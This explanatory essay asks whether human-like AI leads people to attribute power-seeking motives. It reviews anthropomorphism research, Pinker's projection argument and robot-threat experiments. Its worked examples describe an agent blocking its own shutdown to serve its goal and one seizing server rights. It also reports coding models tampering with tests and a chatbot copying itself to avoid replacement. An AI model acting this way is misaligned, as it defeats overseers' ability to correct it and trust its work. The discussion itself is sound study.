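# Whether human-like AI leads people to expect human motives such as power-seeking

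## What it means to attribute motives to an AI system

A bank could give its staff the same fraud-detection software in two forms, one with an animated face that speaks the findings aloud and one that shows them in a table of account numbers and risk scores. The calculations are identical, but staff who use the version with the face may be more likely to think that the software wants something, such as to catch people out or to stay switched on. Whether staff react this way is a question about human psychology, and the answer does not depend on whether the software wants anything.

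Attributing a motive to an AI system means concluding that it acts because it wants a certain thing, such as gain, survival or control. Psychologists treat this as a case of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or motives, to something that is not human. In the debate over AI risk, some critics regard fears of an AI takeover as a projection of human drives onto machines. For these critics to be right, people must attribute motives to machines as well as find them lifelike.

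### When people anthropomorphise

The best-known account of what causes anthropomorphism is a three-factor theory. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed it in *On seeing human* (2007) to explain why anthropomorphism is common but varies between people and situations.

One factor is called elicited agent knowledge. People know more about humans, especially themselves, than about any other kind of agent, so they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* mentions features such as eyes or a voice, which bring humans to mind and make this more likely. Another factor is effectance motivation, the need to understand and predict other agents well enough to deal with them. People can use human intentions to explain an agent's behavior when they have no better explanation. The remaining factor, sociality motivation, is the desire for company,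 which can lead people who lack human contact to find it elsewhere.

Applied to three kinds of machine, the theory gives these predictions:

| Factor | Humanoid robot | Chatbot | Unpredictable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about humans | More anthropomorphism, because the face and body call humans to mind | More, through fluent language and any name or voice | No effect of unpredictability as such; resemblance to a human decides |
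| Need to predict and control | More among people who must work beside it and cannot tell what it will do | More when its answers surprise the user, less when the user has a technical explanation | More, and most of all when a wrong guess would be costly |
| Need for company | More among lonely people | More among lonely people, since conversation is what it offers | More among lonely people, whether or not it behaves predictably |

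The theory is mainly about when people anthropomorphise, and much less about which human characteristics they attribute. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes a robot that has human-like eyes and moves away when a person approaches. One observer may conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. Both have anthropomorphised it, but neither thinks it wants power. Loneliness may even make people less suspicious, since a lonely user has some reason to find a chatbot warm. More anthropomorphism therefore need not lead people to expect more power-seeking.

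Phillips and de Visser also distinguish the human-like features that designers build into a machine from the human qualities that observers attribute to it. Researchers often conflate the two, but either can occur without the other. A robot may have a carefully modelled face and still strike people as a machine. People may also read intentions into a system that no one designed to look human, which Phillips and de Visser call emergent anthropomorphism. The bank's plain table could have this effect if it kept flagging the same customer for no reason the staff could find.

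### Perceived mind and attributed motive

Much of the research on AI examines mind perception, which is how people judge what something can think, do and feel, rather than motives. The standard framework comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In online surveys, respondents compared pairs of characters from a list of thirteen that included an infant, a dog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of eighteen mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain, and respondents judged which character in each pair had more of it. The researchers then grouped capacities that rose and fell together across the characters into two dimensions.

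One dimension, called agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. The other, called experience, covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. A person can rate a machine high on one and low on the other, for example by thinking that a chess program plans very well but feels nothing.

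This scheme classes desire under experience and planning under agency. The popular image of a machine that craves power and plots to get it involves both, so a study that measures only agency leaves out the craving. A study that measures both still doesn't show what people think the machine wants, because the desire item covers only whether a character can want things at all. A respondent could credit a chatbot with rich desires and suppose that all of them are harmless.

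Questionnaires labelled "anthropomorphism" have the same gap. Crowell (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, asked participants to rank fourteen adjectives by how well they fitted a robot. Seven counted as anthropomorphic: thoughtful, considerate, sympathetic, embarrassable, creative, devious and jealous. Only the last two come near a hostile motive, and none of the seven refers to wanting control. The score adds up the ranks, so a robot that seems considerate can score as high as one that seems devious. The Godspeed questionnaire, a set of rating scales for robots, has a different problem. Phillips and de Visser point out that its anthropomorphism scale mixes questions about how human the robot looks with questions about the qualities people attribute to it, so the scale doesn't separate the cue from the response.

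### Social habits and sincere belief

People can also treat a machine as a social partner without holding any view about its mind. Nass and colleagues (1996) worked in a research programme called "computers are social actors", whose central finding is that people apply the social rules they follow with one another to computers. The standard example is politeness. People tend to judge someone's work more favourably when that person asks for their opinion, and computer users do the same when the computer they have just worked with asks them to rate its performance, though they typically deny it.

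Researchers in this tradition were reluctant to use the word "anthropomorphism" for treating computers as if they were human. According to *Anthropomorphism of computers*, a paper on whether the tendency is mindful or mindless, they took the word to mean "a sincere, conscious belief" that computers are human or deserve human attributions, and their participants held no such belief. The paper instead proposes that anthropomorphism may be partly a mindless habit. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon used a separate term, ethopoeia, for responding to something as if it were human while knowing that it does not warrant the response.

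A middle position between habit and belief is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people can think of a car as having "its own agenda" while understanding that real mental states may require a brain. The stance can still guide serious decisions. A chess player who says that the program "wants" the queen will move the queen, and has good reason to, whether or not the player thinks software has a mind.

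Claims about fear of AI depend on which of these attitudes a researcher has measured, and a ticked survey box does not distinguish between them. Thanking a chatbot is weak evidence that the user expects anything of it. Someone who says a chatbot "wants me to upgrade" may be referring to its maker's pricing policy. Someone who predicts that an AI system will resist shutdown may believe it has feelings about being shut down, or may simply find goals useful for forecasting its behaviour.

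### Wanting power and needing it

People who expect an AI system to seek control can explain that behavior in two different ways. They may think the system has a dominance drive, meaning that it desires power or rank over others for its own sake, as some humans and other animals do. Or they may expect instrumental power-seeking, which means acquiring resources or control because they help with some other goal, without desiring power itself.

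Suppose a company tells an AI system to make sure payroll never fails, and the system gives itself administrator rights on every server because a locked server could one day delay a payment. This is instrumental power-seeking. An office manager who collects the same rights because they enjoy making colleagues ask permission is showing a dominance drive. In both cases, one party ends up controlling the servers.

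The payroll example requires only that the system have a goal and be able to plan and act, which are ordinary design aims. The system need not feel anything. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define such assistants as artificial agents whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have specified, with some independence, and they do not assume that it has human-like motivation. Whether real systems would behave like the payroll system is a separate, technical question. An observer who expects the behaviour for instrumental reasons is not, by doing so, projecting a human drive onto the system. Yet both that observer and someone who imagines a power-hungry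 robot would agree with a survey item such as "AI will try to gain control".

### The four-step chain

The idea that human-like machines lead people to fear a takeover, because people expect human motives from them, requires a sequence of four steps:

human-like cue → perceived mind → attributed motive → takeover concern

A human-like cue is a feature that invites people to anthropomorphize an AI system. Takeover concern is the belief that AI systems may take control from humans, or that humans may become unable to stop them. The projection claim holds in full only if human-like cues make people see more of a mind in the AI, seeing more of a mind leads them to infer a motive (in particular, a drive for dominance), and inferring that motive makes them more concerned about takeover.

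A study can support one of these links without testing the others. Researchers who show volunteers two robots and ask how well each can plan are testing the link between cue and perceived mind. If they also ask how threatening each robot seems, they measure something nearer the end of the chain, but they still do not know whether the volunteers inferred a motive. "Threatening" is also ambiguous. A worker may find a robot threatening because it could take over a job, which is a different worry from humans losing control.

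People can fear an AI system without attributing human motives to it. A heavy robot might frighten them because it could fall on them. An automated trading system with no face, voice or name might alarm them because it acts faster than anyone can intervene. To tell whether people who fear a human-like machine attribute human motives to it, researchers therefore need to know what those people think it would do and why.

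### Looks, speech and description

Human-like cues reach people in at least three ways, and a result for one need not hold for the others.

The most heavily studied aspect of human-likeness is how a system looks. A robot may have a detailed face and no body, so appearance is not a single scale from machine to human. Phillips and de Visser recommend that researchers use a database that scores each robot on sixteen human-like features of appearance, including features of the face, the body and the surface (hair, skin, clothing).

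Most present-day AI has no body, so how it talks is the more relevant cue. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) listed seventeen kinds of human-like behaviour in replies from older versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, some taken from a public collection of conversations and some drawn out with the researchers' own prompts. The list includes apologies, expressions of sympathy, and statements that present the system as an agent with purposes, such as explaining the reason for an approach or announcing a decision. It also includes refusals that state what the model "cannot" do as an AI, which the researchers class as claims to rights and autonomy. A disclaimer may thus remind users that they are talking to a machine and, in the same sentence, present that machine as an "I" with limits and commitments.

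The third route is how other people describe a system, which can influence someone who has never used it. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb puts the software in the grammatical position of a speaker. They caution that grammar may not cause anthropomorphism, though it could strengthen it. Headlines that describe a model as having "schemed" or "refused" go further, because these verbs already imply a motive. A reader who then agrees that the model had that motive may be repeating the description and inferring little from any human-like feature.

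### How experiments isolate a cue

People who choose to talk to a chatbot every day probably differ from people who avoid chatbots, so we learn little about the effect of conversation by comparing the two groups. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide which version each participant sees, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers show or tell them. In Crowell's experiment, for example, students heard either that a robot acted on its own or that a person controlled it from another room. They then watched a video of either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot, with the same script and voice. But the humanoid robot was under two feet tall and the other was about five, and random assignment cannot show whether a result came from the robot's humanoid form or its height.

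The experiment also doesn't establish the order of the later steps. Researchers randomly assign who sees the human-like robot, but not how much of a mind each participant perceives in it. If participants who perceive more of a mind also report more fear, the perception may have caused the fear, or the fear may have made them look harder for a mind.

Researchers often report the size of a difference as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much answers vary within the groups. If one group averages 4.6 on a fear scale and the other 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

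An experiment large enough to show that a human-like face changes perceived mind may be far too small to show whether it changes concern about an AI takeover, because effects can shrink quickly along a causal chain. For example, the face might raise perceived mind by half a standard deviation, each standard deviation of perceived mind might raise the attributed motive by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of the attributed motive might raise takeover concern by half a standard deviation. If the face works only by this route, it raises takeover concern by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, standard deviations. Researchers would need about a thousand people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, compared with about 64 for a *d* of 0.5.

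## The argument that takeover fears project human drives onto machines

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is the best-known advocate of the view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human drives onto machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe impose a "parochial alpha-male psychology" on the concept of intelligence by assuming that a clever enough robot would want to depose its masters or take over the world. Pinker (2026) still called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

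### Pinker's premises

Pinker's writings on the subject contain four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal.
2. Humans combine intelligence with a drive to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped both.
3. Engineers design AI systems, so a system will have a drive to dominate only if someone builds one in.
4. People who fear a takeover assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to dominate.

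The conclusion is that people who fear a takeover have mistaken a fact about one species of primate for a fact about intelligence. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compares their fear to a worry that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. On this view, a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker puts the point about design most strictly in an essay published in Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, where he writes that a goal "must be exogenously built into a system".

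Pinker offers less evidence for his claim that worried people assume AI will want to dominate than for his claims about intelligence, evolution and design. In a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published, Pinker pointed to the analogies that worried people use, such as humans wiping out the dodo or conquistadors subjugating indigenous peoples. These analogies draw on human history, but they need not involve a drive to dominate, since the sailors who hunted dodos, for example, wanted meat.

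Pinker has also said, in a video for Big Think, that the people who expect intelligent machines to dominate "all belong to a particular gender", but he gave no survey figures. AI research has long employed far more men than women, so men would be prominent on both sides of the argument, and several leading sceptics, including Pinker, are men.

In his debate with Russell, Pinker distinguished fears of a "will to power" from fears of collateral damage, in which a system pursues a single goal and harms people as a side effect. The standard example is an AI system told to make paperclips that turns all available matter into them, including human bodies. Pinker regards collateral damage as the more common scenario. He objects to it on different grounds, arguing that no competent engineer would give a machine one crude goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it. So by his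 own account, the charge of projection applies only to the less common kind of takeover fear.

### An inheritance from primates

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and reproduce. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to start them. They argue that because AI systems did not go through natural selection, they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and without that instinct they have no impulse to dominate.

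Zador and LeCun speculate that if we had descended from orangutans or elephants, we might not see a link between intelligence and dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. But male elephants fight for dominance, and male orangutans sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun take this as evidence that dominance-seeking depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. The male behavior supports their point about intelligence, but it also makes it harder to say whether an intelligent species descended from elephants would expect intelligent machines to seek dominance.

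Pinker argues, as do Zador and LeCun, that people infer a desire for power from intelligence itself, rather than from a human-like cue such as a face or a voice. If so, a data centre that people consider highly intelligent should worry them as much as a talking robot. In the four-step chain, their claim concerns the link between perceived mind and attributed motive.

### Fluent language as the cue

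In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that we fall for the illusion that AI systems have an instinct for self-preservation because these systems use language so effectively. She contrasts chatbots with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Nobody who asks Sora for a video worries that it will first make sure no one can switch it off. She attributes this to the fact that Sora doesn't communicate with us in language, so we don't think of it as a conscious, thinking entity.

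The comparison fits the everyday experience of both products, but Sora and a chatbot differ in more than language. A chatbot may have access to a company's e-mail, files and servers, where resisting shutdown would have consequences, while Sora returns a clip and stops. People may be reacting to that difference. If so, an agent that doesn't talk should worry them as much as a chatbot with the same access.

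Mitchell also suggests a non-human source for the idea of an AI system that pursues one goal at any cost. She cites an article by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argues that the real-life model for such a machine is the large corporation, which pursues shareholder value whatever the damage. If Chiang is right, some takeover fears are projections of corporate behaviour, and a theory about alpha males or primates does not explain them.

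### How a dull goal can make power useful

The main reply to the projection argument is that fear of a takeover can rest on instrumental power-seeking, as in the payroll example. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that would appear unless designers counteracted them, though the word sounds like the projection that Pinker objects to. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence and argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, because these make success more likely.

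Suppose a museum uses an AI agent to control the humidity in a storeroom. The agent's only goal is to maximise the number of days, out of the next hundred, on which the humidity stays within a safe range. The museum can expect 95 such days if the agent is running and 40 if no one controls the humidity. The agent learns of a 20 per cent chance that staff will switch it off on the first day and leave it off.

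| Situation | Expected good days |
|---|---|
| The agent takes its chances, and nothing would replace it | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 |
| The agent prevents the shutdown | 95 |
| The agent takes its chances, and a better controller (99 good days) would replace it | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 99 = 95.8 |
| The agent prevents the shutdown, but its goal deducts 20 days for overriding staff | 95 − 20 = 75 |

If nothing would replace the agent, it gains 11 good days by preventing the shutdown, even though its goal does not mention survival. The same reasoning applies to resources. If a backup generator would raise the total from 95 to 98, the agent has a reason to acquire one and to stop anyone from taking it away. The calculation works the same way if the goal is train punctuality or paperclips instead of humidity, which is why Bostrom called the intermediate goals convergent.

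The other rows show how this differs from a survival instinct. The agent does best by letting staff switch it off when a better controller is waiting, or when its goal includes a large enough penalty for overriding them. The argument also assumes that the agent knows about the switch, has some way to block it and compares long-run outcomes, none of which is true of an ordinary humidistat. Extending the argument from blocking one switch to taking over the world requires an agent with far greater abilities, a goal that more power would keep serving, and no other goal or safeguard strong enough to restrain it.

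Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker agrees. In the debate with Russell, he said that his own distinction between goals and intelligence is sometimes called the orthogonality thesis, and he traced it to the philosopher David Hume. Both sides therefore agree that intelligence does not make a machine power-hungry, but Bostrom worries that it doesn't make a machine considerate either.

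### Phones, bees and cups of coffee

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is a short version of the instrumental argument, and it requires no human drive. But in a 2025 lecture, discussing a report that a chatbot had copied itself to avoid replacement, Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Someone who heard only the lecture could reasonably have thought he meant a survival instinct.

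Pinker thinks the instrumental argument is fallacious. He says his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that customers would refuse to buy a phone that whined and disobeyed as its battery ran down. A bee dies when it stings to defend its colony, so even a living thing can have goals that require its own destruction. These examples refute the claim that every intelligent system must try to survive at all costs, but not the weaker claim that Omohundro and Bostrom made. A phone makes no plans, and the bee is like the humidity controller with a better replacement, since its death serves the colony.

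Mitchell objects that humans don't behave as the argument predicts. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure no one can stop them. Mitchell concludes that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

Russell uses the same errand to argue the opposite, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. People who go out for coffee do take small instrumental steps, such as bringing money, looking before they cross the road and keeping their place in the queue. They stop there because extra resources would hardly improve their chances of getting the coffee, and because they care about other things, including their friends, the law and getting back to work. Someone with a larger, longer-lasting aim, such as building a company, may spend years acquiring money and influence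 without enjoying power for its own sake.

Mitchell's example counts against the idea that any intelligent agent will turn any request into a bid for control, and it supports Pinker's view that a system with many goals is safer than one with a single goal. But we can't infer from it whether a particular AI system will have the restraints that make people stop at one cup, since that depends on how its developers train it. Anyone who assumes that it will have them because people do is reasoning from human nature, which is the habit that proponents of the projection argument criticise.

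Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque Foundation for Science, raises a different objection, that a system would care about survival only if it had a body it had to keep in working order. He imagines a robot that overheats when it uses its skills and loses them when it doesn't. Such a robot might suggest leaving a job until tomorrow, and it would probably refuse to go to Mars. In Quanta's reading, this defeats Hinton's argument, because self-preservation has to be a system's core goal, not a subgoal. That may be true of caring about survival, but the humidity controller blocks the switch without caring whether it survives.

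### Pessimists who reject human drives

Some of the people most worried about AI also argue against projecting human drives onto machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, reject the idea that AI systems will resent unpaid work and take revenge. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. They say they reject such arguments even when the conclusion suits them.

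They pair anthropomorphism with the opposite error of expecting an AI system to behave like a "mere machine", which they call mechanomorphism. Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989, he dismissed as ridiculous the idea that a computer would ever beat him, since a machine lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way that struck him as "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it beat him in a match. Deep Blue found strong moves by examining enormous numbers of positions, without intuition or any desire to win.

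Pinker's iPhone comparison is open to the same criticism, because what a phone does when you drop it is a poor guide to what a planning agent will do. But mechanomorphism can also increase fear. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who imagines an AI system wiping out humanity by blindly carrying on with its task, like a runaway lawnmower. They think a highly capable system would understand perfectly well what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

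Pinker answers the collateral-damage scenarios by arguing that a system clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand its instructions, because the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. Yet he also holds that intelligence does not supply goals. If so, a system could know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. Pinker can reply that engineers will build in the right goals and test them, but that is a claim about engineering, and the psychology of the people who doubt it is irrelevant to whether it is true.

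Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come from training, a complex process that they think leaves a system acting in strange ways nobody asked for. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also points to training. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

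Suppose a coding model is scored on whether it passes automatic tests. It can earn full marks by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests, and if the grader can't tell the difference, training will reinforce either one. A system that pursues high scores would have an instrumental reason to take over, because it would do better if people could no longer correct its scores. This argument doesn't require a drive for dominance. The engineers wanted working code, but their training rewarded passing the tests, even by tampering, which casts doubt on Pinker's premise that an AI system has only the goals that someone builds in.

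### What models may learn from human writing

AI systems did not evolve, as Zador and LeCun point out, but language models learn from text by people who did. That text includes pleas for mercy, struggles for power and many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model trained to continue such text may reproduce some of these patterns. On this view, a person could be right to expect human-like behaviour from a chatbot, though the same reasoning would not apply to a chess program.

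Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) concede part of this in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, although their paper mainly criticises human-centred assumptions in research on large language models (LLMs). They write that some anthropomorphic framing may be inevitable and even desirable, because people produce the training data and the models are designed to interact with people. They also warn that developers who train a model to show particular human-like traits may struggle to keep out broader human-like patterns. For example, a model trained to be caring may express empathy or validate users when this makes its answers worse.

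Neither point shows that a model wants anything. Ibrahim and Cheng favour the view of Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a model's deceptive behaviour is role-play that depends on the context. If a model expresses discomfort during a safety test, this may reflect an internal state or a habit of expression learned in training. The distinction matters less once the model can act. Mitchell accepts that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

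Human writing contains obedience, flattery, boredom and kindness as well as ambition, so even if we know that a model imitates people, we don't know which of their motives it will imitate in a given situation. This position therefore supports expecting some human-like behaviour, but it doesn't single out a desire for power. Someone who expects a chatbot to flatter its users and make excuses may predict its behaviour well, but a tyrant is only one of the many characters found in human writing.

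### Why people believe it, and whether it is true

The debate often confuses why people fear a takeover with whether a takeover is likely. Projection is an explanation of the fear, but people who fear AI for a poor reason may still be right that it is dangerous. To show that the fear is unfounded, a critic also has to address the arguments that don't depend on projection, such as instrumental convergence and Christiano's account of training.

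The origin of a belief is still relevant when people offer their intuition as evidence. If people would find superintelligent machines menacing whether or not the machines were dangerous, then that feeling is weak evidence of danger. Likewise, confidence that a mere machine could never outwit us may come from mechanomorphism, and it should carry no more weight than the fear.

Pinker has given more than one explanation for the fear of AI takeover. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he blames a habit of abstract reasoning, in which people start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. Projection works differently, because people who project jump straight from intelligence to a lust for power. Both may exist, but different evidence would weaken them. Learning that AI systems lack testosterone would give someone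 whose fear came from a long argument little reason to drop it.

In autumn 2026, Pinker debated the subject in public letters with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI only because they are male or paranoid. Pinker replied that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. But a theory that traces a belief to alpha-male psychology is partly about the people who hold it, so it's easy to see why Alexander took it personally.

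In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) first answered Pinker's argument that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for solving particular problems, not a quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander replied that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that a model just beyond GPT-6 recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This progress undermines Pinker's 2015 reassurance that AI was advancing slowly and would leave people plenty of time to correct it. It also makes a takeover more feasible, but it isn't evidence of whether people who fear one are projecting human motives onto machines.

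### Predictions that experiments could test

Each of these positions implies a prediction about how people will respond to descriptions of AI systems. Omohundro, Bostrom, Christiano, and Yudkowsky and Soares make claims mainly about machines, so the predictions drawn from their work are about people who reason as they do. None of these writers proposed the experiments below.

| Position | Experiment | Prediction |
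|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Measure how much volunteers want power over others, then tell them about a highly intelligent AI system | Those who want power most are the most likely to expect the system to want it, and men expect it more than women |
| Zador and LeCun | First tell one group about cooperative female elephants and another about rank among chimpanzees | The elephant group expects less dominance from an intelligent machine |
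| Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine | Give two systems the same tools and tasks, but let only one hold a conversation | Volunteers attribute a stronger wish to survive to the one that converses |
| Omohundro, Bostrom and Hinton | Vary whether the system's replacement would do its job better or worse | Volunteers expect resistance to shutdown only when the replacement would do worse |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Describe a system as person-like, as a mere machine, or by how its developers trained it, and ask volunteers to predict its recorded actions | Those who learn about the training predict best |
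| Christiano | Explain to one group how training can reward gaming the grader | Takeover concern rises, but belief that the system desires power does not |
| Ibrahim and Cheng | Ask volunteers to predict a language model and a chess program by imagining a person in its place | The method works better for the language model |

The replacement experiment is the most direct way to distinguish belief in a survival drive from instrumental reasoning. Researchers could tell volunteers about the humidity controller and ask whether it would try to stop staff from switching it off and replacing it. Volunteers who think it wants to live should expect it to resist even if its successor would keep the storeroom in better condition. Those who reason as Omohundro and Bostrom did should expect it to resist only if the successor would do worse. Asking only about a worse successor would not separate the two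 groups, because both should expect resistance.

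## Experiments on human-like bodies and perceived threat

Psychologists often study reactions to human-like bodies by showing volunteers different robots and asking how threatening or unsettling each one is. These experiments cover the first and last steps of the four-step chain better than the motive in between. Their results also depend on what the volunteers take "threat" to mean.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of perceived threat, following studies of how human groups see one another. A realistic threat is a danger to people's jobs, resources or safety, as when a warehouse packer expects to lose work to a robot arm. An identity threat is a danger to what makes humans distinct or special. A retired actor with no job to lose may still feel this kind of threat when a robot performs Hamlet well.

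### An android and a plainly robotic humanoid

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested how a robot's looks and abilities affect both kinds of threat. Their 311 participants, all in the United States, each watched one of four documentary-style videos about robots, which included a one-minute interview with a robot. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android whose hair, skin and clothing copy its engineer's. Others saw NAO, a humanoid that has a head and limbs but is easy to tell from a person. The researchers filmed the two robots to appear similar in size.

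The videos also differed in whether they compared the robots' abilities with those of humans. In one version, viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at physical tasks, such as weightlifting and tennis, and mental tasks, such as chess and problem-solving. In the other, they heard only that the robots could do these tasks.

In a pilot study, 85 other people rated the android 5.10 and NAO 4.05 for human-likeness on a seven-point scale. They thought the two robots were about equally capable. NAO's score is near the middle of the scale, so the experiment compared a very human-like robot with a moderately human-like one and did not include a robot that looked like an appliance.

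After the video, participants answered questions about robots in general. The table gives their average scores, where 7 is the highest level of threat.

| Kind of threat | What viewers heard | Android | NAO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Robots outperform humans | 4.88 | 4.25 | 0.63 |
| Realistic | No comparison | 4.33 | 4.49 | −0.16 |
| Identity | Robots outperform humans | 4.56 | 3.65 | 0.91 |
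| Identity | No comparison | 3.87 | 3.74 | 0.13 |

When viewers heard that robots outperform humans, the android raised realistic threat by 0.63 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation within the two groups, about 1.25, gives a medium effect (*d* of about 0.5). The same calculation for identity threat gives about 0.6. When viewers heard no comparison, the differences between the robots were too small to distinguish from chance.

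The android's appearance mattered only when it came with the claim of superior ability. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. For realistic threat, the claim changed the effect of appearance from −0.16 to 0.63, a shift of 0.79 points. If appearance mattered equally in both versions, chance would produce a shift that large less than once in a hundred experiments. The shift for identity threat was almost the same, at 0.78 points.

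Superior ability did not raise perceived threat on its own either. Viewers of NAO gave slightly lower threat scores when they heard that robots outperform humans, though this difference could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the claim by Pinker, and by Zador and LeCun, that people infer a desire for power from intelligence itself. If they are right, NAO's viewers should also have felt more threatened when they heard that robots beat people at chess and problem-solving. But the test is indirect, because the video also mentioned weightlifting and tennis and the questions did not ask about power.

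The researchers also asked participants to rate their support for robotics research, including public funding for it, on a ten-point scale. Among those told that robots outperform humans, support averaged 5.12 after seeing the android and 5.85 after seeing NAO. Among those who heard no comparison, support was higher after the android (5.94) than after NAO (5.21), although this difference was only marginally significant. A lifelike body can apparently make people either more or less favourable to robots.

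### What a high threat score means

The five items on the realistic threat scale included the statements that the growing use of robots is causing more job losses and that robots will directly threaten human safety and wellbeing in the long run. People can agree with the first because they expect companies to save on wages, and with the second because they expect accidents or think armies will use robots as weapons. These dangers come from a machine's weight or from what other people do with it.

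The identity items are even less related to concern about a takeover. For example, someone can agree that advances in robotics challenge the essence of being human after watching a harmless android tell a joke.

A person who expects robots to seize power would probably agree with the safety item too, but readers cannot tell from the score how many participants, if any, had that in mind. Other researchers have asked about motives more directly, for instance by testing whether people expect a humanised machine to be selfish.

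Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that films such as *The Terminator* may have taught viewers to associate capable androids with war against humans. They suggest viewers may also assume that a plainly robotic machine is under human control, even when it outperforms people. Either explanation would link the result more closely to concern about a takeover, but the researchers did not measure these beliefs. They also didn't ask how much of a mind viewers saw in the robots, so the experiment doesn't test either of the middle steps in the chain.

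### Photographs of androids and fear of losing control

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) came closer to asking about takeover in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*. They proposed that people object to androids because androids blur the boundary between humans and machines. In their first experiment, 182 Italian volunteers each saw photographs of one robot, which was either mechanical (a snake-like robot, for example), a two-legged humanoid, or an android that closely copied a human body.

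Participants then rated four statements about damage to humans and human identity: that the robot lessens the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that it could easily serve evil purposes, and that it "will soon control humans". In the statement about evil purposes, the bad motive belongs to whoever uses the robot. The statement about control expresses concern about a takeover but doesn't specify the robot's motive.

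In a second experiment, 51 psychology students judged all three types of robot. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) then repeated this design three times with students at a Dutch university, using new photographs in the last experiment. The table gives the average damage scores, again out of 7.

| Participants | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 Italian volunteers, one robot each | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
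| 51 Italian students, all three types | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| 55 Dutch students, all three types | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
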